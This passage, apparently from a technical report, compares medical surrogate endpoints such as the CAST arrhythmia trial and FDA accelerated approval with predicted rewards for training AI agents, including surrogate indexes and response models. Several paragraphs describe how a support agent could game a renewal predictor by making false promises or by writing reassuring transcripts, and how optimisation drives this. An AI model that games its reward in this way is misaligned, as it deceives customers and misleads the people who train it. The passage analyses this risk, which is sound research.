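Under the first, once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. If blood pressure is the surrogate, patients with the same blood pressure must die at the same rate whichever drug they take. This is the surrogacy condition in statistical form, and it holds if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate and nothing else influences both. The second criterion only requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome. (Prentice states both for the death rate at every moment, given the surrogate's whole history up to then.)

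The first criterion is hard to meet, as Prentice shows with breast cancer screening. A trial could finish sooner by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths, but the definition of "advanced" would have to meet two conflicting requirements. It would have to be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer had almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women with one had the same risk whether or not they had been going to screening.

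Whether a measurement can be used as a surrogate endpoint also depends on the treatments being tested. Blood pressure might work for comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for a cholesterol drug, which prevents heart disease in a different way.

For the support agent, Z is the version of the policy and S is the predictor's forecast. The first criterion requires that customers whose conversations got a forecast of 70% renew at the same rate whichever version wrote the replies, so a predictor calibrated on the old version has to stay calibrated on the new one. Tests on past conversations can't establish this, because older versions wrote the replies in all of them.

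### How a better surrogate can mean more deaths

Take an invented heart drug and 2,000 patients, half of whom receive it. The surrogate is a steady heart rhythm.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a steady rhythm | 300 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 6 (2%) | 48 (6%) |
| Patients with an irregular rhythm | 700 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 42 (6%) | 20 (10%) |
| All deaths | 48 | 68 |

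The drug gives 500 more patients a steady rhythm, and in both groups patients with a steady rhythm are less likely to die. Yet the drug raises the number of deaths from 48 to 68. The steadier rhythms prevent 20 deaths (4% of 500), but the drug also adds four percentage points to the risk of everyone who takes it, which causes 40 deaths (4% of 1,000). Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

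A predictor trained on the untreated patients could be perfectly calibrated on them. It would still forecast only 28 deaths with the drug (2% of 800 plus 6% of 200), instead of 68.

The support agent could do similar damage by promising a feature that the company has no plans to build. The customer would leave the conversation happy, as customers who renew often do, but would learn that the promise was false before the ninety days are up.

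*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the biostatistician VanderWeele proposed for anyone relying on a surrogate. Could the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Could some other factor, such as general good health, explain the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome? Could the treatment change the surrogate in some people, while the outcome depends on the surrogate only in others?

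A drug that affects only the surrogate can still do harm if it improves the surrogate in patients whose health doesn't depend on it and worsens it in patients whose health does. Suppose an irregular heart rhythm is harmless for 90 of 100 patients and dangerous for the other 10. If a drug steadies the rhythm of 50 of the 90 and disturbs the rhythm of 5 of the 10, then 45 more patients have a steady rhythm, but 5 more are in danger.

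Statisticians have since derived conditions that rule out the paradox. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews this work and adds a criterion for learned surrogates, which should stay positively aligned with the treatment's effect on individual patients throughout a range of conditions that the researcher specifies. The criterion gives no assurance outside that range, where a newly trained policy may well lie.

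### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known real case resembles the invented one. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, but according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether this also prevented deaths.

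The trial enrolled patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried up to three drugs on each patient (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to find one that suppressed the beats. They succeeded with 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%. Only those patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the active drug or a placebo. This was a very fair test of the theory behind the surrogate, because everyone who got a drug in the main trial had already had their extra beats suppressed by treatment.

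The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because too many patients on the drugs were dying. The final totals were 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The deaths by cause were as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
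| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed minor arrhythmias but increased fatal ones. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

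The researchers also recorded non-fatal events, including fainting, new heart attacks, heart failure and rhythm disturbances that the drugs might have provoked. These were about equally common in both groups, so a surrogate that added them to the count of extra beats would also have failed to reveal the harm. A trial without a placebo group might not have revealed it either, because 63 deaths among 755 people with damaged hearts might not have looked unusual. Even in their final analysis, the researchers couldn't explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

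Moricizine had not shown the same excess, so the researchers continued testing it in a second trial, described in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). They sought patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped this trial early too, after more patients died on moricizine than without it in the first two weeks.

A failure in one setting, like a success, may not carry over to others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far when they applied the result to other kinds of heart disease, because the trial had enrolled only people who had had a heart attack.

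### Correlation across patients and across trials

Patients who had more of the extra heartbeats did die more often. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) calls this patient-level surrogacy. Trial-level surrogacy means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Researchers need several randomised trials to measure it. Each trial, or each comparison within one, supplies one point on a graph of the treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate. R² is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that effects on the surrogate account for.

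A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes well and still be a poor predictor of a treatment's effect. Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery, and in some of them no cancer remains by the time of the operation. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with this complete response had relapses and other such events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But treatments' effects on the rate of complete response explained only about 3% of the variation between trials in their effects on relapse and other such events (a trial-level R² of 0.03, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.25).

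Buyse and colleagues give three explanations. Treatments can affect survival directly, as the heart drugs did. Patients with milder disease do well on both the surrogate and the outcome, whatever they take. Finally, doctors act on the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, those patients may catch up, which would erase the first treatment's advantage. A software company would produce the same effect if it phoned every customer it predicted was unlikely to renew.

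For agents, the patient-level correlation is measured across rollouts and shows whether conversations with higher forecasts end in renewal more often. Every AUC reported for a judge is a patient-level measure. The trial-level correlation is measured across trained policies and shows whether a larger rise in a policy's average forecast during training comes with a larger rise in its renewal rate. A company can calculate the patient-level correlation from old records, but for the trial-level correlation it has to train several policies, assign customers to them at random and wait to see who renews. Han and colleagues' correlation of 0.95 across versions of Meta's chatbot is closer to a trial-level correlation, but Meta hadn't trained those versions to raise the forecast.

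A strong trial-level correlation can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers use progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. Across ten trials from a period when patients had few options after a first treatment failed, R² was 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues point to the better treatments that had become available to patients whose cancer had grown, which could weaken the correlation even if progression-free survival was measured just as well.

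*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule that Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments uses to judge the evidence for a surrogate. A surrogate is highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% interval for the trial-level correlation is at least 0.85, an R² of 0.72. It is invalid if the upper end is no more than 0.70, an R² of 0.49. Complete response in breast cancer is clearly invalid by this rule. Disease-free survival in a type of early breast cancer, one of the successes that Buyse and colleagues describe, has an R² of 0.85, but even this surrogate falls just short of highly reliable because its interval starts at 0.67, below the required 0.72.

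### The record of accelerated approval

In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval, which lets it approve some drugs for serious conditions based on surrogates that are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, after which the FDA converts the approval to a regular one or the drug loses its approval. Most of these approvals have been for cancer drugs, usually because tumours shrank or stopped growing for a time.

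Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that 178,708 people in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older adults, got these drugs before the FDA made a final decision or the study period ended. Of these patients, 45.3% received a drug that trials have shown to lengthen life for that use, and 17% received one for a use that its manufacturer or the FDA later withdrew.

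Early access gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months for each patient treated. Three approvals accounted for 68.4% of the total: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That figure was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

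The 45.3% is a share of patients, so a few widely used drugs strongly affect it. Naci and colleagues counted a benefit only where a trial had found a statistically significant one, so the remaining patients' drugs didn't all fail. Some of those drugs may lengthen life a little, or improve it in ways that survival doesn't measure.

Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024), in *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, counted approvals instead of patients and included regular approvals as well as accelerated ones. Of 392 cancer approvals from 2006 to early 2023, 125 (32%) had shown a survival benefit by the time of the study, most of them when they were approved. Of the drugs approved on a surrogate, researchers later tested 147 for survival, and 38 (26%) showed a benefit. About a third of all approvals remained untested for survival.

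When drugs were approved on a surrogate endpoint and survival was measured later, a survival gain was confirmed about one time in four. This may understate how often the drugs work, because a trial can easily miss a small gain, particularly if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens. It may also overstate it, because Elbaz and colleagues counted a drug as a success if any one trial was positive, even if others weren't.

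In at least one case, a drug approved on a surrogate endpoint did harm rather than just failing to show a benefit. In December 2014 the FDA approved olaparib for some patients with ovarian cancer and an inherited BRCA mutation. The evidence was the share of patients whose tumours shrank in a trial of 137 people. The confirmatory trial assigned 266 patients to olaparib or chemotherapy. *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* (Zettler, 2025) reports that olaparib had a negative effect on survival and that the manufacturer withdrew the indication. The first trial couldn't have revealed the effect on survival because it had no comparison group.

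Surrogates can also undervalue a good treatment. Checkpoint inhibitors are drugs that help the immune system attack a cancer. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* gives a correlation of only 0.42 between their effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival, apparently because progression-free survival doesn't reflect their longer-term benefit. Nivolumab and pembrolizumab are both checkpoint inhibitors, so two of the three approvals that produced most of the life-years were for drugs whose value this surrogate measures badly. A trainer whose predictor had the same weakness would under-reward some of the agent's best behaviour.

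### Surrogates that worked

Some surrogates have worked well. Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) report in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* that in people with HIV, a fall in the amount of virus in the blood reliably predicts slower progression and a lower risk of AIDS. The FDA also accepts HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as a surrogate in trials of diabetes drugs.

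Viral load has an advantage over extra heartbeats as a surrogate because the virus causes the disease. The drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying, so most of their benefit has to come from lowering viral load. Extra heartbeats may be largely a sign of heart damage, and suppressing them doesn't repair that damage.

A correlation across patients isn't enough to validate a surrogate endpoint, as cholesterol shows. Low LDL ("bad") cholesterol and high HDL ("good") cholesterol are both associated with fewer heart attacks. Cardiologists accept lower LDL as a surrogate for reduced heart attack risk, but Ayupova and colleagues note that raising HDL with drugs didn't consistently reduce that risk. Records of untreated patients alone would have given similar reasons to trust both measures.

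Waiting for the outcome can also harm patients, who would have lost an estimated 76,164 years of life if they had had to wait for the FDA's final decision. Imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia, also reached patients early through accelerated approval. A programme in which most drugs disappoint can still be worth having if a few bring benefits this large, though it is worth more if the failed drugs leave the market quickly.

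The time a surrogate saves varies. In the early breast cancer trials that Buyse and colleagues analysed, it took about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about thirteen years for 20% to die, so using the surrogate could halve the length of a trial. But Van de Weerdt and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer drugs in which the time saved was relatively limited. The support agent's trainer saves a larger share of the wait, because a same-day forecast removes nearly all of the ninety days.

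### Confirmatory trials, and how often they slipped

Accelerated approval depends on a confirmatory trial to detect when the surrogate endpoint wrongly predicted a benefit. Naci and colleagues report that nearly half of the indications approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. The FDA was also sometimes slow to act when a trial had failed.

Once a drug is on sale, manufacturers have less reason to hurry its trials, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. Infigratinib, a drug for bile duct cancer, left the market because its manufacturer couldn't enrol enough patients, so nobody learned whether it worked. In *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*, Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues (2025) followed up 15 accelerated approvals for digestive cancers, including infigratinib's. By January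 2025, two had become regular approvals, three had been withdrawn and ten were still unresolved. Nearly all dated from the second half of the study period, so some of the ten may have needed more time.

A completed confirmatory trial doesn't always show whether a drug improves the outcome that the surrogate was meant to predict. Naci and colleagues note that for more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory trial also used a surrogate. This helps to explain why, in their results, about 80% of patients received drugs for indications that the FDA later converted to regular approval, but only 45% received drugs shown to lengthen life. A software company would make the same mistake if it checked its renewal forecasts against customer satisfaction scores instead of actual renewals.

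In December 2022, Congress passed a law allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The FDA used this power in 2024 to decline approval of the lymphoma drug odronextamab because the confirmatory parts of its trials had not begun enrolling patients. In draft guidance that December, the FDA said it generally intended to enforce the requirement, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA also planned to set conditions such as enrolment targets by the date of approval, and to refuse accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial wasn't feasible. In January 2025, the FDA issued another draft, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, on when a trial counts as under way.

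In May 2026, the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026) still described the power to require an early start to confirmatory trials as new, and linked it to data showing that trials begun before approval are more likely to finish on time. Confirmatory trials continue to lead to withdrawn approvals. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that in June 2026 the cancer drug Tazverik lost its indications for a lymphoma and a sarcoma after a safety problem emerged in its confirmatory trial.

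For the support agent, the equivalent rule would require the company to randomly assign some customers to the old policy before releasing the new one. Once every customer has the new policy, the company has no comparison group, and renewals may change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### How far the comparison carries over to agents

Software companies can run such tests far more easily than drug companies. The 12 breast cancer trials took nearly 12,000 patients and years of follow-up. At 1,450 conversations per version, a company could compare 12 newly trained policies with the current one using about 19,000 conversations within the same ninety days. That would give it a first estimate of the correlation across policies, at least for differences of about four percentage points or more. It could also base its forecasts on a surrogate index, which combines several early measurements, and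 check those forecasts in the same way.

Mistakes are also easier to reverse than in drug approval, since a company can restore an earlier policy in minutes. But it can't undo only the mistake, because training stores everything a policy learns in the same parameters. Going back to last month's version also discards whatever the agent has learned since. Nivolumab's manufacturer, by contrast, could withdraw it as a treatment for liver cancer, after a trial found it no better than the existing drug, and keep selling it for melanoma.

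A validated surrogate may not stay valid for long. Buyse and colleagues warn that evidence from older drugs may not apply to a drug that works in a new way. Such drugs appear every few years, whereas every training update changes the policy slightly, and a few hundred updates can produce a policy that behaves in ways no earlier one did.

The larger difference is that training optimises the agent directly against the surrogate. Drug companies also select for surrogates when they choose which molecules to develop and at what dose, and the doctors in the arrhythmia trial chose each patient's drug by its effect on extra heartbeats. But those doctors chose among three existing drugs. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy thousands of times, each time toward whatever the predictor scored higher, which can lead to over-optimisation.

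The agent can also interfere with the measurement in a way that a drug can't, since a drug can't alter a scan without altering the tumour. Zettler compared tumour measurements by the doctors running 20 cancer trials with those by independent reviewers who didn't know the patients' clinical condition, and found no significant difference in response rates overall. In trials like these, the tumours do shrink, and the doubt is over whether patients live longer as a result. A language model writes much of the transcript that the predictor reads, so it can raise the forecast without changing anything about the customer.

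## Predicting delayed business results from early signals

Besides the transcript, a customer's behavior in the two weeks after talking to the support agent is early evidence of whether they will renew. For example, they may export invoices every day or stop logging in. This evidence takes longer to arrive than the transcript, but the agent can't produce it just by writing something reassuring. Economists have a standard method for estimating a delayed result from such signals.

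### How a surrogate index works

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed combining several early outcomes into one number, the predicted value of the late outcome. The method needs two sets of data. Old records contain each customer's characteristics X, early signals S and late outcome Y. A new experiment contains X, S and the treatment A, but no Y yet. The analyst uses the old records to estimate

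Ỹ = E[Y | S, X],

and calculates Ỹ for everyone in the experiment. If a coin toss decided who got the treatment, its estimated effect is the average Ỹ with the treatment minus the average Ỹ without it.

Suppose that 90% of past customers who exported invoices in the two weeks after a conversation later renewed, as did 60% of those who didn't export any. The company then tests a new version of the agent, and 80% of customers who talk to it export invoices within two weeks, compared with 70% for the old version. The index averages 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% for the new version and 81% for the old one. After two weeks instead of ninety days, the company can estimate that the new version raises the renewal rate by three percentage points.

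The index also removes noise, as a perfect forecast does. If the rates in the records are exact and apply to the new version, about 290 conversations per version give an 80% chance of detecting the three-point difference with the index, compared with about 2,500 using renewals themselves. In a job-training experiment in California, Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller, as if the experiment had been about 2.4 times as large.

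Using several signals helps because each one is a noisy measure of something the company can't see, such as satisfaction. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, show that this noise shrinks the estimated effect. In their simplest model, k equally noisy signals recover a fraction

k·v / (k·v + e)

of the true effect, where v is the variance of satisfaction and e is the variance of the noise in each signal. If v and e are equal, one signal recovers half the effect, four recover 80% and nine recover 90%. This matters mainly when the company weighs the effect against a cost.

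### Three assumptions that a business can break

The index gives the right average effect if the treatment is randomised and if two further assumptions, surrogacy and comparability, hold.

Randomisation can use different odds for different kinds of customer, as long as the analyst knows the odds and every customer has some chance of each treatment. A company breaks the randomisation if it offers the new agent first to its most enthusiastic clients, who would have exported more invoices anyway.

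Surrogacy is Prentice's first criterion with customer characteristics added. Among customers with the same S and X, Y must be independent of the treatment. Suppose the new agent ends each conversation by mentioning the customer's renewal date. Customers use the software as before for two weeks, but more of them cancel when the date comes, so surrogacy fails. In their work on discounts at *The Boston Globe*, Yang and colleagues cite a similar case, a field experiment in which a telecommunications company's attempt to keep customers raised cancellations, apparently by making customers more willing to switch and more aware of their past usage.

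Comparability requires that early signals relate to the late outcome in the same way in the old records and the new experiment. Suppose a competitor launches a free invoicing tool after the company has collected its records. If everyone's renewal rate falls by ten points, both predicted averages are wrong by the same amount, and the estimated effect is still right. But if the competitor attracts only active customers, and their renewal rate falls from 90% to 75%, the true effect is 1.5 points, but the index still gives 3. Comparability can also fail if the company's software changes what it counts as an export.

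A company can guarantee only the first of the three assumptions, by running a proper experiment. Yang and colleagues expect one of the other two, comparability, to be approximately true at best.

### When early and late behaviour have a common cause

Randomising the agent doesn't randomise what customers do afterwards. Suppose exporting invoices has no effect on renewal, but growing companies export them and renew 90% of the time, while other companies don't export them and renew 60% of the time. The old records would look the same as before. If the new agent persuades another 10% of customers to export invoices, and none of those companies are growing, they still renew 60% of the time. The index forecasts a gain of three percentage points, but the true gain is zero.

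Surrogacy fails here even though the agent can affect renewal only through the early signal. Among customers who export invoices, 90% of those who talked to the old version renew, but only 86% of those who talked to the new version do, a group that includes companies that aren't growing.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in streaming services. People with more free time watch more and also keep their subscriptions longer, so a company that ignores free time will overestimate the long-term value of anything that increases watching. In the worst case, a change raises early engagement but lowers retention, which is known as the surrogate paradox.

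Their solution is to learn from past experiments. If the tests that raised watching the most also raised retention the most, free time can't be the explanation, because each test compares random groups. But most tests barely change either measure, so the differences in both averages are mostly chance. Both averages come from the same people, so their chance errors are correlated, and a simple regression brings the confounding back. Bibaut and colleagues therefore split each test's users, measuring the early signal in one part and the late outcome in the other. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends this to flexible machine-learning models.

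Few companies have hundreds of past experiments on their support agent. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) offers a method that needs only old records and two indirect measurements of the hidden factor, which in the invoice example is growth. The first, W, might be how many people the customer hired in the year before the conversation. W may predict renewal, but it must be linked to the agent and the invoices only through growth or characteristics already in X. The second, Z, might be the customer's answer to a later survey about how business is going. Z may be related to the invoices, but it must not itself affect renewal.

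The method looks for a function h that satisfies

E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X]

in the old records, then uses h in place of the ordinary index. Simply adding hiring to the ordinary index would only partly correct for growth, because hiring is a noisy measure of it. The survey answer has different errors, so what the two measurements share comes from growth. This lets the method separate the effect of growth on renewal from the effect of exporting invoices.

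Hung and Chen tested the proximal method on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the data from a randomised experiment in two, then hid fourth-year earnings in one half and who had been offered training in the other. The early signals were earnings and employment in the second and third years. The real effect on fourth-year earnings was $15.30 a week. The ordinary index estimated it at $7.05, or $7.30 with W and Z added as ordinary inputs, while the proximal method estimated $16.43.

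The ordinary index was too low here because people earn less while they train. In the old records, low early earnings tend to indicate low ability and therefore low later earnings, so the index counted the earnings lost to training as a sign of lower later earnings. A support agent that spends a customer's afternoon setting up the software properly could be scored too low for the same reason.

The result is promising but not strong. The proximal estimate has a standard error of $7.92, so its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32 and includes the ordinary index's estimate. The choice of Z, whether English was the person's first language, is also debatable because first language could well affect fourth-year earnings directly. The method still assumes that the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome, so it would not help with the agent that mentions renewal dates.

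### Two checks against outcomes that companies waited for

An experiment at *The Boston Globe* tested whether an index leads to good decisions. In August 2018, Yang and colleagues picked 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers at random, with higher odds for those likely to cancel, and cut their price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They then learned two rules for deciding who should get the discount. One used 18-month revenue predicted from the first six months of payments and reading, and the other used actual 18-month revenue.

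The rule learned from predictions earned $8 less in actual revenue per subscriber than the rule learned from real outcomes, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two rules agreed on 72% of subscribers. Rules learned directly from short-term revenue, measured over one to six months, did not detectably beat giving no discounts.

The interval still includes a sizeable loss. The index projected that targeting discounts would gain $40 per subscriber over three years, so losing $24 in half that time would matter. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the 18-month outcome included revenue from the first six months, which had already passed. The study's headline gain of $4–5 million is a projection made with the index, so it isn't evidence that the index works.

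An index built on one month of data produced a rule no better than giving no discounts, while indexes built on two to six months produced better rules. After one month the discount was still running, so customers had not yet reacted to the price going back up. For the same reason, a support agent that hands out temporary credits would need signals from after the credits expire.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied many more decisions in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, which covers 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used a simple linear model to predict each member's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days, then checked whether Netflix would have made the same launch decisions with these predictions as with the observed outcomes. A version qualified for launch if its effect was positive and statistically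 significant.

Launch decisions based on the index matched those based on the full 63 days about 95% of the time. Precision was 79%, meaning that 79% of the versions that would have been launched based on the index also qualified on the full 63 days. Recall was 65%, meaning that the index identified 65% of the versions that qualified. These figures imply that only about one version in ten qualified, so never launching anything would have matched about 90% of the time. Precision and recall are therefore more informative than the match rate. None of the versions that the index wrongly identified as qualifying was significantly harmful at 63 days.

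Shorter tests may be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the good versions. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed versions, while cutting each test from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that the extra tests cost little and that the extra ideas are as good as the first ones. As with the newspaper, part of the outcome was already known, because the 63-day average includes the 14 observed days.

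Both studies are good evidence that an index can help a company choose among a few interventions, but using one as the reward for thousands of training steps is harder. A launch decision depends on an average over many people, so errors about individuals mostly cancel, while a reward has to score one rollout at a time. Training would also keep changing the policy to raise the index, whereas the newspaper's first experiment had a single discount and Netflix's engineers designed each algorithm before the index scored it.

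The signals also arrive too slowly to train a language model in the usual way. With a 14-day index, a trainer who uses only fresh rollouts could make about 26 updates a year, compared with about four with a 90-day outcome.

### An agent that runs a simulated wholesaler

SMB Bench (Bansal and colleagues, November 2026) simulates a produce wholesaler, which is a harder case because the agent makes many connected decisions every day. Each morning for 90 days, the agent searches the business's records, compares suppliers' offers and orders 18 to 20 kinds of fresh produce for walk-in shoppers and six restaurant and catering accounts. If an account's delivery would fall short, the agent can buy the missing produce locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

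Many consequences arrive late, and the records don't show sales lost to empty shelves. In some quarters, accounts that receive short deliveries order less in later weeks, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce their volume by two-thirds. Of 16 leading models, only three made more on average than a fixed buying rule, which earned $6,412 a quarter. The best, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749, while a scripted version of an expert buyer earned $10,795.

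The agents often had the early signal but failed to act on it. Accounts reacted to shortages in 323 quarters, and agents wrote down the link between short deliveries and falling orders in 69 of them. They protected all six accounts within three mornings of writing it down in only 12 of those 69.

The connections between decisions also explain why Bansal and colleagues' daily onion score rose while the quarter's profit fell. The score was calculated for one product on one morning, as if that order affected nothing else. Suppliers charge a delivery fee on orders below a minimum weight, so the cost of an onion order depends on what else is on the truck. Stock lasts several days, so a large order today can mean waste or forced discounts later in the week. All purchases also draw on the same cash, so money spent on onions can't be used to replace a restaurant's missing tomatoes. In early prototypes,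 aggressive ordering filled the storerooms until the warehouse turned away as many as 306 cases in a quarter.

The surrogate index's surrogacy assumption failed because orders affected profit in ways that the onion score didn't measure. An index based on the state of the whole business each evening, including its cash, the age of its stock and its customers' recent orders, would account for most of these effects.

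Training on the quarter's final result instead of the onion score brought only an uncertain gain. On a business kept out of training, the trained model lost $4,495 a quarter and the untrained model $5,984, a difference of $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133. Behaviour changed more clearly. The model withdrew protection from customers partway through the quarter 5.8 times on average before training and 1.0 times after.

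The quarter's profit is observed within the simulator, but it serves as a predicted reward if the goal is to have the agent run a real wholesaler, with the simulator as the outcome predictor. The simulator's connection to real firms is indirect. Bansal and colleagues fitted shoppers' demand to a public retail dataset, based price differences on US government reports and shelf lives on university storage guides, and checked the workflow with wholesalers. They used no company's private records and didn't test the agent in a live firm.

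They also wrote the rules for how customers and suppliers react, and kept only the delayed effects that cost an inattentive buyer at least 0.25% of revenue in at least four of the six stores. This is a sensible way to test whether agents notice delayed effects, but because of this selection, the effects in the simulator are probably larger than those a typical wholesaler would see.

The best behaviour depends strongly on how customers are assumed to react. During development, Bansal and colleagues added instructions telling the untrained model to protect every account from the first day and to limit stock to what would sell before its price had to come down. Average profit rose by $10,616 in quarters where customers punished shortages and fell by $9,346 in normal quarters. These averages come from only 6 to 12 quarters per version of the instructions, but the differences are large enough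 that a trainer would need to know how real customers react before trusting the simulator's reward. The most direct check would be to run the simulator on a real wholesaler's orders from past quarters and compare its predicted profits with the actual ones.

### Learning from sales that actually happened

A car maker took the opposite approach and waited for the real outcome. Zhang (2026), in *SalesLoop*, describes a model that ranks potential buyers so that sales staff know whom to contact first. Each month, the system collects the conversions of the previous 30 days and updates the model. A lead that doesn't convert earns nothing, and one that does earns

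1/log₂(r + 1) × (1 − t/30),

where r is the rank the model gave it and t is the number of days until it converted. A lead ranked first that converts on day 3 earns 0.9, and one ranked 1,000th that converts on the same day earns about 0.09. (A sale on day 30 earns nothing, the same as no sale.)

The company tested the system for 160 days on 16.5 million leads in two provinces. It randomly assigned half of the 280 sales specialists in the test to the updated model and the other half to a frozen copy of the starting model. In one province, specialists with the updated model made 2,142 conversions, against 2,046 for those with the frozen copy (4.7% more, p = 0.047). In the other, they made 2,653 against 2,441 (8.7% more, p = 0.002). In the province with the smaller gain, the updated model was behind for about the first 70 days.

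This is better evidence of business value than any simulation, but it doesn't show that observed rewards beat predicted ones, because the comparison was with a model that didn't learn. It also leaves open whether the benefit builds up over repeated updates, as Zhang believes. The gap did widen over time, but the offline scores Zhang reports after four updates are identical to those after one.

Observed outcomes can mislead too. Zhang points out that a lead converts partly because it was promising and partly because someone worked on it. The model's ranking influences which leads get worked on, so a high rank can help produce the sale that later seems to justify it. The reward could strengthen this effect, since it gives more credit for sales to leads the model had ranked highly.

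Waiting was practical here because the outcome took only 30 days and the model produces one score per lead, so there are no long rollouts whose actions need separate credit. With millions of leads, even a conversion rate of about 1.5% provides plenty of examples. Still, the system received only about five updates in 160 days. Zhang suggests using test-drive bookings and showroom visits to update it weekly or daily.

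The company has the records to build a surrogate index from those signals. But test-drive bookings could mislead it, because keen buyers book without prompting and a specialist who learns that bookings count can persuade less interested people to book. A third group of specialists, using a model updated weekly on predicted sales, would show whether the benefits of faster updates outweigh the extra errors.

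## Reward models fitted to real users and customers

The car maker's model ranked buyers but did not exchange messages with them. A company whose agent talks to customers has a log of every reply and what the customer did next. It can use that log to train a response model, a classifier that predicts what a real person will do after a given reply, such as write again, press thumbs-up, ask for a human or buy something.

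Most chatbot training relies instead on a preference model, which predicts which of two replies a paid rater would choose. Raters have no task of their own to complete and no subscription to renew. A response model also differs from a user simulator, in which a language model plays the customer. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, for example, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent for the Chinese company Meituan on a language model's judgment of whether simulated customers would buy.

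### What a missing reaction means

Most people who like a reply do nothing about it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the feedback that a company observes as a product:

Y = Y* × T.

Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on liking it, for instance by copying the text. If nobody copied a reply, users may not have liked it, or they may have liked it without being inclined to copy it. Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and copy half of the ones they like, while they like 90% of friendly chat replies but copy only 2% of the ones they like. The copy rates are 30% and 1.8%, so a classifier trained on copies would score factual answers far higher, even though users like them less often.

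The method estimates both probabilities and uses them to correct the labels. Out of every 100 factual answers in this example, users leave 70 uncopied, including 30 that they liked. An uncopied factual answer therefore gets a label of 30/70, or 0.43, instead of 0. The method worked well on public datasets in which the researchers knew the true ratings and hid some of the positive ones. Real logs are harder because a 30% copy rate could mean that users liked 60% of the answers and copied half of those, or that they liked 30% and copied them all. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of both probabilities are correct.

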